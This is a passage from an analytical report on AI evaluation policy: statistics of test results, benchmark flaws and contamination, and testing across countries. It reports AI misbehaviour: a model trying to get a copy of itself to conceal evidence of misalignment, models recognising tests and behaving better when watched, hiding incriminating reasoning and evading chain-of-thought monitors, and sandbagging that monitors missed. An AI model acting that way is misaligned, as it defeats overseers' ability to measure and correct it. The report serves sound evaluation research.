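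Some critics object to the uncertainty itself. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners to punish companies in conflict with the administration. Conner imagined officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. He offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but the public could not detect it under the present secrecy. Mowshowitz objected to "ad hoc opaque politicized decisions" about who gets frontier models.

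The critics disagree on the alternative. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, wants much less control. He complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Transformer argues that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight and that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto.

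The events of 2026 make the second position more convincing. If a model can take over a weakly defended network and its safeguards fail, a government needs some way to stop the release within hours. The US government found one by stretching export controls, which were written for another purpose. Without a power designed for such cases, the next administration will probably do the same.

### One agency on both sides of the test

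The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, makes the narrower criticism that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The order's wording leaves some doubt about this, since other agencies help develop the benchmark and the director must consult several officials. Still, nobody outside the government has to check either decision. An error in the benchmark could go unnoticed for years, because the people who wrote it would also be reading the results.

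Liu's remedy is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services after an outside assessment. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water utility could then see whether it qualified, and a refused applicant could ask why.

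The criteria would be easy to publish and would remove much of the suspicion around early access. The assessors would help less, because the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. The assessors could make disagreement visible by also sending their findings to the congressional intelligence committees, which can read classified material.

### From the test to a reviewable decision

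The dispute over Fable was about whether its filters kept its hacking ability from the wrong users. The classified benchmark would not have settled this, because it measures what a model can do, and nobody doubted that Fable was good at hacking. Settling it would have required a safeguard test and a definition of failure that separates repairing a flaw from exploiting it. The government and Moussouris apparently had different definitions.

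Suppose a law had let the Commerce Department suspend a model for 14 days if CAISI's testers, posing as ordinary customers, obtained a working attack in at least 5 of 100 tries. The public would have known the limit, the number of tries and the definition of a working attack, while the tasks stayed classified. Anthropic would have known before release that this was the test. If Fable had failed, the department would have had to give written reasons within days and share the secret parts with lawyers who have clearance. A judge could then have decided whether the ban should continue past the 14 days.

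The figures are invented. Anthropic could still have argued that 5 per cent was too strict or that the testers were unusually skilled, but a court could have examined those claims. The EU's emergency powers show that a law can let a regulator act quickly while keeping its decisions open to court review.

A statute of this kind would not have covered GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to the limit and a court has nothing to review when a company consents. Conner's demand for disclosure, whatever authority the government uses, would help here. Officials who ask a developer to delay a model could be required to record the request, its expiry date and the test result behind it, and to publish the record once the model is released. A company could still give in to pressure, but the next company would know what the government had asked for and on what evidence.

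## When a test result can be believed

A judge reviewing a ban on a model would need to know how far to trust the test behind it. Tests can err in either direction, and which error does more harm depends on the kind of test. When evaluators look for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into networks, a score that is too low does the most harm because officials then leave a risky model alone. When they test safeguards or behaviour, a score that is too good does the most harm. A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test may cause a false alarm, but memorising the answers to a safety test may let an unsafe model reach the public.

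### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model fails all 50 of its attempts to break into a practice network. The calculation that limits an unseen rate of misbehaviour works here too. Its 95 per cent upper bound on the model's true success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The model could therefore still succeed about 5.8 per cent of the time, or about 58 times in 1,000 attempts. An attacker can afford 1,000 attempts, which would cost about $1,200 at the $1.19 that AISI estimated for a full run of DeepSeek V4-Pro on its cyber range.

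More attempts would lower the bound. Ruling out a success rate above 1 per cent takes 299 failures in a row, and ruling out 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. At the $85 a run that AISI estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, 2,995 runs would cost about $255,000. An evaluation body might pay that for one important test but not for every test of every model. Evaluators can learn more from each failed run by counting partial progress, as AISI does with the steps of its range.

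The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent evidence. Suppose the 50 attempts were ten at each of five networks, and the model either always breaks into a given network or never does. Repeating a task then adds no evidence, so the testers have five results instead of 50, and the model could be able to break into as many as 45 per cent of similar networks.

In February 2026, NIST published guidance on AI benchmark evaluation. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, an estimate of performance on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Governments usually need the generalised figure, because attackers are not limited to the targets that were tested. NIST recommends a family of statistical models for estimating it. These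 can quantify uncertainty more precisely than simple averages, but only if evaluators specify the statistical model correctly.

Readers cannot do these calculations without knowing how many questions a test contained. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that OpenAI had not given this number for its internal test of how often GPT-6 Astra makes things up. A score of 95 per cent on 20 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 75 to almost 100 per cent, while on 2,000 questions the range shrinks to roughly 94 to 96.

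Reuel and Hardy also described "benchmaxxing", in which a company re-runs a test under different conditions to get a higher score. On a 100-question test that a model gets half right, luck alone typically moves the score by about 5 points, and the best of ten such runs will be nearly 8 points too high on average. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this with Astra. Re-running a test this way is misleading when a company uses the result to advertise a product, but it is legitimate when testers want to know the most an attacker could get out of a model, provided they report how many set-ups they tried.

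A developer can report safeguard results in terms of what an attacker would achieve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports some jailbreak results by the number of attempts an attacker gets. The model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every attempt. Averaging over attempts would make it look safer. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The share of these attacks that its models resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with Astra. If each attack were independent, an attacker would have needed about 18 tries for an even chance of getting through before Astra, and about 330 with it. That is a large improvement, but 330 tries is not many for an automated attacker.

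### Low scores and weak tests

A high score on a capability test is usually stronger evidence than a low one. Suppose half of all models have a dangerous ability, testers manage to bring it out in 60 per cent of those that have it, and a model without it passes 1 per cent of the time by luck. A model that passes then has a 98 per cent chance of having the ability, and one that fails still has a 29 per cent chance. If testers could bring the ability out in 95 per cent of the models that have it, the chance after a failure would drop to 5 per cent. A low score therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried to bring the ability out.

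The test itself may also be flawed. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the standard measures of programming ability for 18 months. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug in open-source software. The model receives the faulty code and a description of the bug, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden automatic checks. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older tasks and discarding the faulty ones.

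The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for the reason. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a particular way of writing the fix, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

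About 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16 per cent of the set, are faulty. A model that wrote good fixes without guessing the hidden requirements would have struggled to score above 84 per cent. Officials using the test for early warning would have seen progress slow down and might have relaxed, even though much of the slowdown came from the test.

Reading a model's failed attempts is the best way to tell whether it lacks the ability being tested. A failure is evidence of inability only when the testers can see that the model understood the task, had the tools for it and still got it wrong. AISI read the failed attempts when Claude Mythos Preview failed on the institute's "Cooling Tower" range. The work is slow, but evaluators can concentrate on failures that would change a decision.

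### Whether the tasks stand for the risk

A test is valid if its score reflects what decision-makers care about, and even a perfectly run test can fail this standard. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) give the bar exam as an example of a poor stand-in for legal reasoning. They also note that a fixed set of questions misses how people use a system, including people trying to break it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed how wide the gap between written test scores and real help can be.

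CAISI has asked evaluators to first write down what they want to measure and how the result will be used. According to *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026), CAISI also warns in its draft guidance that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers, and less well for subjective or changing tasks and tasks in which a person works with the model. Many of the risks that worry governments involve a person in this way, such as a model coaching a beginner through an attack.

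Once the purpose is written down, evaluators can list how the test differs from real conditions and judge whether each difference raises or lowers the score. On AISI's ranges, the lack of active defenders makes models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-run company, while the token limit makes them look less dangerous. If some differences raise the score and others lower it, evaluators can't tell whether it is too high or too low, and they need another kind of evidence.

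Evidence that a test result can be believed usually comes from the place where people use the system. Ho and colleagues recommend pilot projects, randomised trials and continuing measurement, scaled to the risk. US federal agencies already have to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before deploying it. Private buyers have no such rule, and a contract may stop them from checking. One leading law school nearly signed a licence for an AI product that barred the school from any "test or review" of the system, but it negotiated the clause away at the last minute.

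Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94 per cent accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, records every case in which a doctor overrules it, and watches for changes over time. The other let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first can defend a decision to keep the system. An official who receives a score from a developer without the supporting records is in the same position as the second hospital.

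### Contamination and wear

A benchmark becomes contaminated when its questions or answers get into the material that developers use to train models. OpenAI's audit found this in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks came from public software projects that many developers use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a setting that the task description did not mention, and the model's working notes showed that it had learned the setting from the software's release notes during training.

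To find out how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the set. GPT-5 could adjust its approach over 15 turns, and another model judged how much the answers revealed. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks, and Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI checked that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. The exercise shows that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this exposure added to any model's score.

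OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

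The top score on SWE-Bench Pro looks suspicious given that audit. Human reviewers judged 249 tasks, or 34.1 per cent, to be broken. About 9 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken mainly because their checks were too lenient, while roughly a quarter rejected sound solutions or misled the model. A model without inside knowledge should therefore have struggled to score above 75 per cent, yet the best score was 80.3. We cannot tell from the score alone whether models guessed the hidden requirements, had seen some of the answers, or were tested on tasks that the reviewers judged too harshly.

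### Tasks that the model has never seen

The standard remedy is a held-out task that nobody could have used in training, such as one written after the model's training data ends. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the public test of attacks on Chrome, OpenAI repeated the exercise on 20 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Astra again succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer tokens. It also found two flaws that nobody had known about. Memorised answers cannot explain these results, but 20 flaws are too few to measure the gap accurately. Those flaws are now public, so they cannot be used as a held-out test for the next model.

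Developers can apply the same idea to safeguards. Training a model to resist the attacks in a safety test raises its score but may not help it resist other attacks. For its jailbreak tests of Astra, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an automated attacker whose output it had never used in training. However, the attacker was OpenAI's own, and outside attackers might use different methods.

Keeping the questions secret works for longer than writing new ones, but someone has to hold them. In July 2026 NIST published *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map*, a plan for a government service that would do this. Under the plan, outside organisations supply private datasets with a task attached, developers submit models voluntarily, and NIST scores every model in a closed environment with the same method. Contributors find out how the leading models perform on their own problems,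 which gives them a reason to share data. NIST will name each model on a public leaderboard and give a measure of uncertainty with every score.

The service launched with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the tests cover controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons), with 641 trials; checking genetic variants, with 10,000; and recognizing public emergencies in images, with 3,000. None of them concerns a dangerous capability. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks eventually, but it warns in its *AITE FAQ* that results on the current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data or tasks.

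Test questions are harder to keep secret with closed frontier models, because they pass through the developer's computers and the company could record them. The EU's power to have logging switched off is useful for this reason.

Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could examine the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public. In a secret test, the same faults could have distorted decisions for years. The US government's classified cyber benchmark is an extreme case of this secrecy. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also refused to hand over key documents about the framework around the benchmark.

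Esposito and Zhang resolve much of the conflict by separating the questions from the procedure. They want the questions kept in protected pools under independent governance. Publishing live questions destroys their value, but publishing how experts wrote them, who checked them and how the scoring works makes the result easier to trust. An evaluation body could also publish each question when it retires it, so that outsiders can look for faults, though a year or so late. If questions are too dangerous ever to publish, as with some biology tests, a few outside experts with clearance would have to check them.

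### Models that recognise a test

Held-out tasks do not prevent evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may detect that a situation looks artificial even if it has never seen the question. If it then behaves better than usual, the test measures only its behaviour under observation.

Evaluators first noticed that models sometimes suspect they are being tested mainly because the models wrote it in their chain of thought, the working notes many models produce before they answer. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its scenarios had to become more realistic.

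Counting how often a model mentions being tested has become a less reliable guide to how often it notices tests. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being under an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, against 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo did not treat this as clear progress, since the newer model might notice tests less often or might only write about them less often.

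A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate p in ordinary use, recognises a share w of its tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers will then observe a rate of

(1 − w)p.

If p is 2 per cent and the model recognises half of its tests, testers see 1 per cent. If its successor recognises 90 per cent, they see 0.2 per cent. The new model looks five times better although it behaves the same in use. Testers cannot correct for this without knowing w, the share of tests the model recognises, and they have no good way to estimate w if the model doesn't mention its suspicions.

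When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it wrote that it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if later models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to escape detection. It suspected this because OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR had seen the model reason about the test environment. METR thought testing before release could not settle the matter, because settling it takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

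OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI also found that Astra could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. A few days after publication, the company added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In November, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

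Critics have questioned individual tests on the same ground. In one of its main alignment tests, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and planted a second answer in the surrounding test software, to see whether the model would take a shortcut it had no permission to take. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model could easily recognise this set-up as a test, so its good conduct there proves little. The objection weakens the result but does not show that Astra behaves badly elsewhere.

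The most promising remedy so far is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write its own. Staff then search the replies for bad behaviour and estimate how often it will occur after release. Later they check the forecast by repeating the measurement on real traffic, a step few testing methods include.

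The first results come from an OpenAI study of GPT-5.4, summarised in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*. The study looked at types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The simulation predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a method based on deliberately difficult prompts. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also reports that models showed signs of suspicion about as often in the simulation as in real use.

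Replaying past conversations works least well where the danger is greatest. An agent that works with files and other software changes its surroundings, so testers would have to recreate those surroundings convincingly. Past conversations also contain few examples of what users will try with an ability that no earlier model had. If a type of misbehaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, testers need about 300,000 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The conversations belong to the developer's customers, so outsiders rarely get access to them. Even METR's embedded team at Anthropic cannot see customer data.

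### Sandbagging

Evaluation awareness does more damage when a model uses it to hide an ability than when the model only behaves better during the test. Misbehaviour might still be caught later, but a model that conceals its skill at hacking or biology may escape the safeguards its real ability calls for. Deliberate underperformance on a test, by a model or its developer, is called sandbagging.

OpenAI tested its monitors by telling GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose, or sandbag, and checking whether they would notice. They did not, so a clean report from those monitors is weak evidence that a model has not sandbagged. The result does not show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative, and OpenAI stresses that most of its findings of this kind come from tests in which it had asked the model to evade monitoring.

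GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results show how hard it is to decide whether to believe a test. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on tests for OpenAI's lower danger threshold in biology, and only slightly better on OpenAI's tests for the higher one. The outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Thezvi believes the best explanation is that the model noticed it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. That is possible, but the groups used different tests, small samples vary by chance, and a model that has learned to be more cautious about dangerous requests will also score lower. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

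Evaluators can check in two ways whether a model has an ability that its score doesn't show. They can briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If its score rises more than such short training could explain, the model probably already had the ability. They can also compare a dangerous skill with harmless ones that draw on the same knowledge. If a model excels at ordinary laboratory planning but fails at a sensitive version, the gap needs an explanation. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could cause the same gap without the model hiding anything, so evaluators would have to ask the developer what it had removed. Both checks require more access than the public version of a model offers.

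Disagreement between independent testers is useful. If OpenAI alone had tested GPT-6.2 Astra's biology skills, readers would have seen a small decline and might have felt reassured.

### The measurement trap

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) attribute problems of this kind to a "measurement trap", in which a measure becomes a target and so stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart described this effect in monetary policy in 1975, and schools that teach to the test are a familiar example. They think AI makes the trap worse because a test can be gamed without anyone planning it. Developers compete on benchmark scores, and training rewards whatever raises them.

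Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the way the engine ran until the test was over, which the US Environmental Protection Agency learned in 2015. Gasser and colleagues compare this with AI testing. A developer could do the same with a model, and they add that a model can adapt to test conditions without any person telling it to.

The Volkswagen comparison fits evaluation awareness very well, except on the question of blame. Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had done, so prosecutors could look for the code and the people who wrote it. If a model learned during training to behave well when observed, its developer may be as surprised as the regulator. A ban on cheating would not cover this case, so a law would need to require developers to look for the habit and report it. The Volkswagen scandal came to light after researchers at West Virginia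 University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads and found far more pollution than in the laboratory. The nearest equivalent for AI is measurement after release, the area in which NIST found methods least mature.

Gasser and colleagues offer three main remedies. One is for regulators to use several measures that limit one another instead of a single combined score. In hiring software, a measure of accuracy would stand beside a measure of equal selection rates between groups, so that a company could not improve one by sacrificing the other unnoticed. In an example from AI safety, OpenAI's system card plots how safely a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. A model that refuses everything would do well on safety and terribly on helpfulness.

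Using several measures has a drawback that they do not discuss. If a regulator required a model to pass five independent safety tests, each of which fails a safe model 5 per cent of the time, it would reject 23 per cent of safe models. Allowing a retest with fresh tasks after a single failure would reduce that share, but somebody has to write that rule before the results come in, or officials will be free to pick whichever measure suits them.

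The next remedy is an expiry date, after which a test would be invalid unless somebody had confirmed that it still worked. The last is a standing review, in which an evaluation body keeps checking whether its scores still track the ability or risk they are meant to measure. Reviewers would look for scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading models whose scores bunch together, gains on the test without gains in practice, and signs of contamination. All four were visible with the programming benchmarks. OpenAI published the audits of those benchmarks even though its own models were in the ranking, and a public body would have been a more natural reviewer.

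Gasser and colleagues close with the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, which produced blurred images after its launch in 1990. Its mirror had passed inspection because the instrument used to check it was badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent cross-check. Likewise, reviewers of AI evaluations who use the same kind of test as the evaluators will repeat their mistakes.

### Whether every test must decay

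Gasser and colleagues argue that a test inevitably decays under this kind of pressure. They overstate part of their argument when they write that models absorb the lessons of a test while taking it and adapt immediately. A model's parameters do not ordinarily change during a test. It learns from the test only if somebody later trains it on the questions, on published answers or on similar tasks, and developers and evaluators can each help prevent that.

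The formula that Esposito and Zhang use for the worth of a single question helps to separate the causes. It is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z).

Here d is how well the question tells models apart, θ is its difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, so a question is most informative when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have trained towards it. A question with z at 0.8 keeps a fifth of its value.

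Evaluators can keep z low by keeping the test secret. NIST has tested face recognition on hidden photographs for decades, and its tests are the best counterexample to the claim that tests inevitably become less reliable. However, a face-matching algorithm can't recognize that it is being tested, as a more general AI model might.

The rise of c has a different cause. Models pass the test because they have become better, as happened with AISI's Zero Energy range. That test involved no trap and it worked, but it can no longer measure further improvement. This weakens early warning, because officials need to see how fast abilities are growing beyond the old limit.

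If a law asks only whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability T, its test needs only questions with a difficulty near T, and those remain just as useful after the best models have passed that level. In the formula, T replaces c and stays constant. A regulator can still use AISI's older range, "The Last Ones", to test whether a new open model can take over a small, weakly defended network. The expensive work of writing ever harder questions matters for tracking the frontier, but much less for enforcing a threshold that has already been set.

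Broken questions are a separate problem from contamination. OpenAI found contamination much rarer and milder in SWE-Bench Pro than in its predecessor, but it retracted its recommendation of the benchmark, mainly because so many tasks had been faulty from the start. Better checking before publication could have caught many of them, and OpenAI notes that AI models now make such checks much cheaper.

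This leaves evaluation awareness as the strongest support for Gasser and colleagues' claim. Neither secrecy nor fixed thresholds prevent it, and signs of it increased from one OpenAI model to another in about two months. Nobody has shown that it will defeat every realistic test, but there is no reliable way to measure it.

### Rules that rest on tests with an expiry date

A law can base a duty on a test that will go out of date if the law names the ability to be tested and a testing body, roughly as Virginia's face recognition law did, and lets that body choose the tasks. The body can then update the tasks without changing the duty.

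The results need expiry dates too. Srivastava and Sah set out a simple rule for any decision D based on evidence E. A regulator should act only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where Conf is its confidence that the evidence justifies the decision and τ is a bar fixed in advance, higher when a mistake would cost more. Evidence has to stay current to support that confidence. A result can go stale because the developer updates the model, and it can also go stale when the model stays the same, because people build better tools around it. An open-weight model that failed a hacking test in January may pass it in October with a better scaffold. Srivastava and Sah leave open how to calculate the confidence, so their rule disciplines a decision without producing a number.

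The law also has to provide for a test that expires without a successor. If the duty to test lapses too, a legislature can quietly abolish the duty by cutting the evaluation body's budget, and developers gain from every delay. If no model can go on sale until a new test exists, an understaffed office can halt a whole industry. A better default would be to require developers covered by the rule to submit a safety case to the regulator while no valid test exists, using whatever evidence they have. That would be slower and less certain than taking a test, so the industry would have a reason to want the new test written.

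How long a test should remain valid depends on how many people can see it. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months in public, and its successor went from hard to nearly useless in well under a year, so annual renewal would be too slow for a public benchmark in a fast-moving field. A secret test of a fixed ability might last several years. Its owner would still have to check it whenever developers changed their training methods, because a new method could teach a model to recognise tests that earlier models did not.

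## When two test results can be compared

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task in a hacking test every time it tries. One laboratory gives it a single attempt at each task and reports a score of about 20 per cent. Another allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. All ten attempts fail with a probability of 0.8^10, so this laboratory reports about

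1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89 per cent.

Both laboratories are honest and both numbers are correct, but an official who compared one laboratory's score for this model with the other's score for a competitor could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

A reader who knows only the number of attempts cannot convert a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score. The conversion needs the success rate p for each task, because the ten-attempt score is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^10 over all the tasks. A model that solves a fifth of the tasks every time and the rest never would score 20 per cent with either one attempt or ten. Real models lie between this case and a model with the same success rate on every task. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two open models ten attempts at each of the 79 hacking tasks in the Intercode benchmark. One model solved 45 of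 the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 39.

Which score is more useful depends on who will use the model. A hacker can see which of ten attacks worked and ignore the rest, so the ten-attempt score better reflects the threat. A patient who asks a medical question ten times usually can't tell which answer is right, so the single-attempt score is the better guide.

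### What else has to match

The amount of computing a model may use on each task can matter as much as the number of attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Scores rose substantially in hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks, and newer models generally gained more than older ones. The extra tokens helped little on medical questions.

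UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how the token budget affects the time horizon, the length of task a model can finish reliably. For the leading models, the estimate on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI had kept to 2.5 million so that its results would be comparable with one another. The cap made them comparable, but it cut off the longest tasks first, because a model uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on week-long work.

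The token budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. Over the past year's models, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens. That difference would shorten AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods. The earlier lead-time example assumed that defenders need six months, evaluators test every two months and the danger level is a 16-hour task. The alarm must therefore sound eight months before models reach that level, and the shorter doubling time would lower the alarm threshold from 4.9-hour tasks to 2.4-hour tasks.

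McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish a curve of scores at many token budgets. If one laboratory stops at 10 million tokens and another at 50 million, readers can still compare their results at any budget up to 10 million. The curve also needs a note on whether the model received feedback, because some evaluators tell the model whether its answer is correct and let it try again, while others only record the answer.

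Other settings can mislead readers too. El Filali and Bedar note that evaluators can mark a multiple-choice test by measuring the probability the model assigns to each option, or by asking it to write an answer. The probability method is cheaper but may overstate ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (July 2026) advises outside evaluators to record most of the settings in the table below.

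| Setting | How it can change the result | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and prompts | A small change in the format of a question can shift the score | The tools, the final prompts and the versions that testers discarded |
| Time and effort | A model that runs out of time or tokens looks less able | The time limit, the token budget and the reasoning effort |
| Model version | Two companies may host the same open model, one of them in a compressed form | The exact version and the provider |
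| Safeguards | A filter can turn a correct answer into a refusal | Whether safeguards were on, and any jailbreak the testers used |
| Scoring | An AI judge may pass an answer that a person would fail | The marking rules and how often the judge agreed with people |
| Human baseline | "Ten hours of expert work" may be a measurement or a guess | Who the people were and whether anyone timed them |

A model's name is not enough to identify the version tested. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's older cyber ranges. Two laboratories could therefore have tested "Mythos Preview" and reported different results without either making an error.

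### One protocol for several countries

There are three ways to make results comparable. Evaluators can all follow one protocol or report enough detail for others to adjust the numbers, or statisticians can link different tests on one scale. A shared protocol sounds the simplest, and members of the network have tried it several times.

Seah and colleagues describe the network's third joint test, which institutes from eight countries and the European Commission carried out in 2025. Part of it measured whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools, and native speakers in the participating countries graded the results. Some tasks were openly criminal, some hid a malicious instruction in a file, and some were innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contained a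 password.

The larger, closed model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language. The smaller, open model passed between 14 and 35 per cent. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model. Each model attempted each task once, so a typical score could be off by about 8 points either way by chance alone. The testers had to translate the tools as well as the tasks. Sometimes a name changed in the task but not in the tool, so the tool failed, and the agent could fail the task for reasons unrelated to its safety.

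The grading varied by language too. Two AI judges marked the same work as human graders and disagreed with them on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. A government that relied on an AI judge alone could mistake the judge's weakness in a language for a weakness in the model being tested.

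In the hacking part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office changed one setting at a time on two open models. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Tokens beyond about a million hardly helped, but a protocol based on that finding would have set a token cap far too low for the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, some of which came out within a year.

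Singapore and Korea then tried a stricter comparison. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 12 routine office and customer-service scenarios with no attacker. In one, an agent had to schedule a meeting with another company and send a summary of their previous meeting, without revealing that its employer was thinking of suing that company. Each institute wrote six of the scenarios. Both ran all 12 ten times for each agent, using the same models and the same AI judge, but each built its own testing software.

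The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and handled all the data safely.

| Agent | Singapore's scenarios, Singapore's software | Singapore's scenarios, Korea's software | Korea's scenarios, Singapore's software | Korea's scenarios, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16.7 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Model B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| Model C | 23.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

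Model B comes first in every column, and five of the six pairs agree to within 5 points. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap is 23 points, more than chance would readily explain. Almost all of that gap came from task completion. Model B handled the data safely in all 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea, but it completed the task correctly in 35 runs in Singapore and only 21 in Korea.

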